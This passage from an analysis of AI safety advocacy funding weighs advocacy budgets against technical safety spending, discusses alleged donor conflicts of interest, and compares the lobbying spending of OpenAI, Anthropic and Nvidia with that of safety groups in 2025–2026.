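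The ratio can't settle the argument, because nobody knows what it should be. Much of the $800 million pays for technical work on making AI systems safer, which lobbying can't replace, while a good lobbying team may need only a few million dollars. The effect of additional money is a more useful guide than the ratio. Moving 1% of the other AI safety money into advocacy would have given advocates about $7.8 million more, an increase of almost 40%, and most researchers would hardly have noticed. This is a good argument for spending somewhat more on advocacy, provided that capable groups could use the money.

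Williams's survey gives some evidence that the groups could use more money. In 2025, the AI Policy Network, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, PauseAI US and Secure AI Project were all seeking funding, though nonprofits nearly always are. The CAIS Action Fund had begun the year with enough in the bank to cover more than nine months' spending. CAIP's experience also shows that a group can hire too fast when money is plentiful.

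There is little direct evidence about whether lobbying for AI safety works. Williams read some of the research on citizens who contact their legislators and found most of it poor, though there were some signs of an effect. He expected studies of professional lobbying to be no better and concluded that nobody should be confident either way. A funder who wants proof before funding a group could wait a long time, because nobody can measure the effect of lobbying groups that are too small to have much influence.

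One of the reasons for caution has since weakened. Funders had hoped to keep AI safety out of party politics, but in 2026 unions, Democratic donors and AI company employees paid for campaigns aimed mostly at Republicans. Refusing to support a careful, bipartisan group no longer keeps the subject nonpartisan, and may only leave more of the work to people who are happy to take sides. The danger of a badly written law remains, and is arguably greater now that Congress is discussing binding rules.

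### Do donors protect their investments?

Some readers of Williams's essay suspected that conflicts of interest explained the shortage of advocacy money. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Advocacy groups want governments to make AI companies do things they would rather not do, which could reduce the companies' value.

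The reader who made this argument thought funders could be biased without being greedy. People take pride in a business they have backed, and its success gives them more money for good causes. A funder may also hire staff who already trust AI companies, so nobody ever has to reject a grant for a selfish reason. He didn't think either man was greedy, since Moskovitz is giving most of his fortune away.

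Williams doubted that profit was the explanation. He thought some important funders sincerely believed AI companies could behave responsibly, and so saw early lobbying for rules as premature. Open Philanthropy had earlier called the idea that money motivated it or its grantees "misguided", and pointed out that it funded many people in AI policy who did not share its concerns about catastrophic risk.

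Financial ties to AI companies have not stopped donors from funding advocates of AI regulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center for AI Policy even though the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, which now wants courts to be able to halt dangerous systems. Anthropic employees have funded campaigns to elect politicians who want to regulate AI.

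The subtler version is much harder to test, because a funder who sincerely trusts AI companies and a funder whose investments encourage that trust would make the same grants. Funders could help by publishing their reasons for rejecting advocacy groups and the size of their stakes in AI companies. Readers of the essay didn't know how large Moskovitz's stake was, so they couldn't judge how much it might matter.

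### How the groups compare with AI companies

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled from a year earlier and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, so Anthropic must have spent less than $1 million and OpenAI a little over $600,000 in the second quarter of 2025. Encode reported $50,000 for that quarter in its filing with the U.S. Senate (2025), so OpenAI spent at least 12 times as much.

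The gap with the CAIS Action Fund was smaller. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 had nearly doubled in a year to $2.22 million and Anthropic's had nearly tripled to $3.53 million. Based on these figures, each company spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025, more than two and a half times what the Action Fund reported for that entire year.

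Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in Stan's figures for the same three companies. The higher count may include reports from outside lobbying firms, so a comparison over time should use only one of the two sources.

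The companies' totals are larger than the amount spent opposing the safety groups, because Anthropic and OpenAI also lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defense contracts, and Anthropic supports some of the rules that safety groups want. In the elections, by Gage's count, safety and populist groups outspent the industry's super PACs by more than $16 million. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told the Project On Government Oversight in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which was a fair complaint about most lobbying budgets but wrong about the elections.
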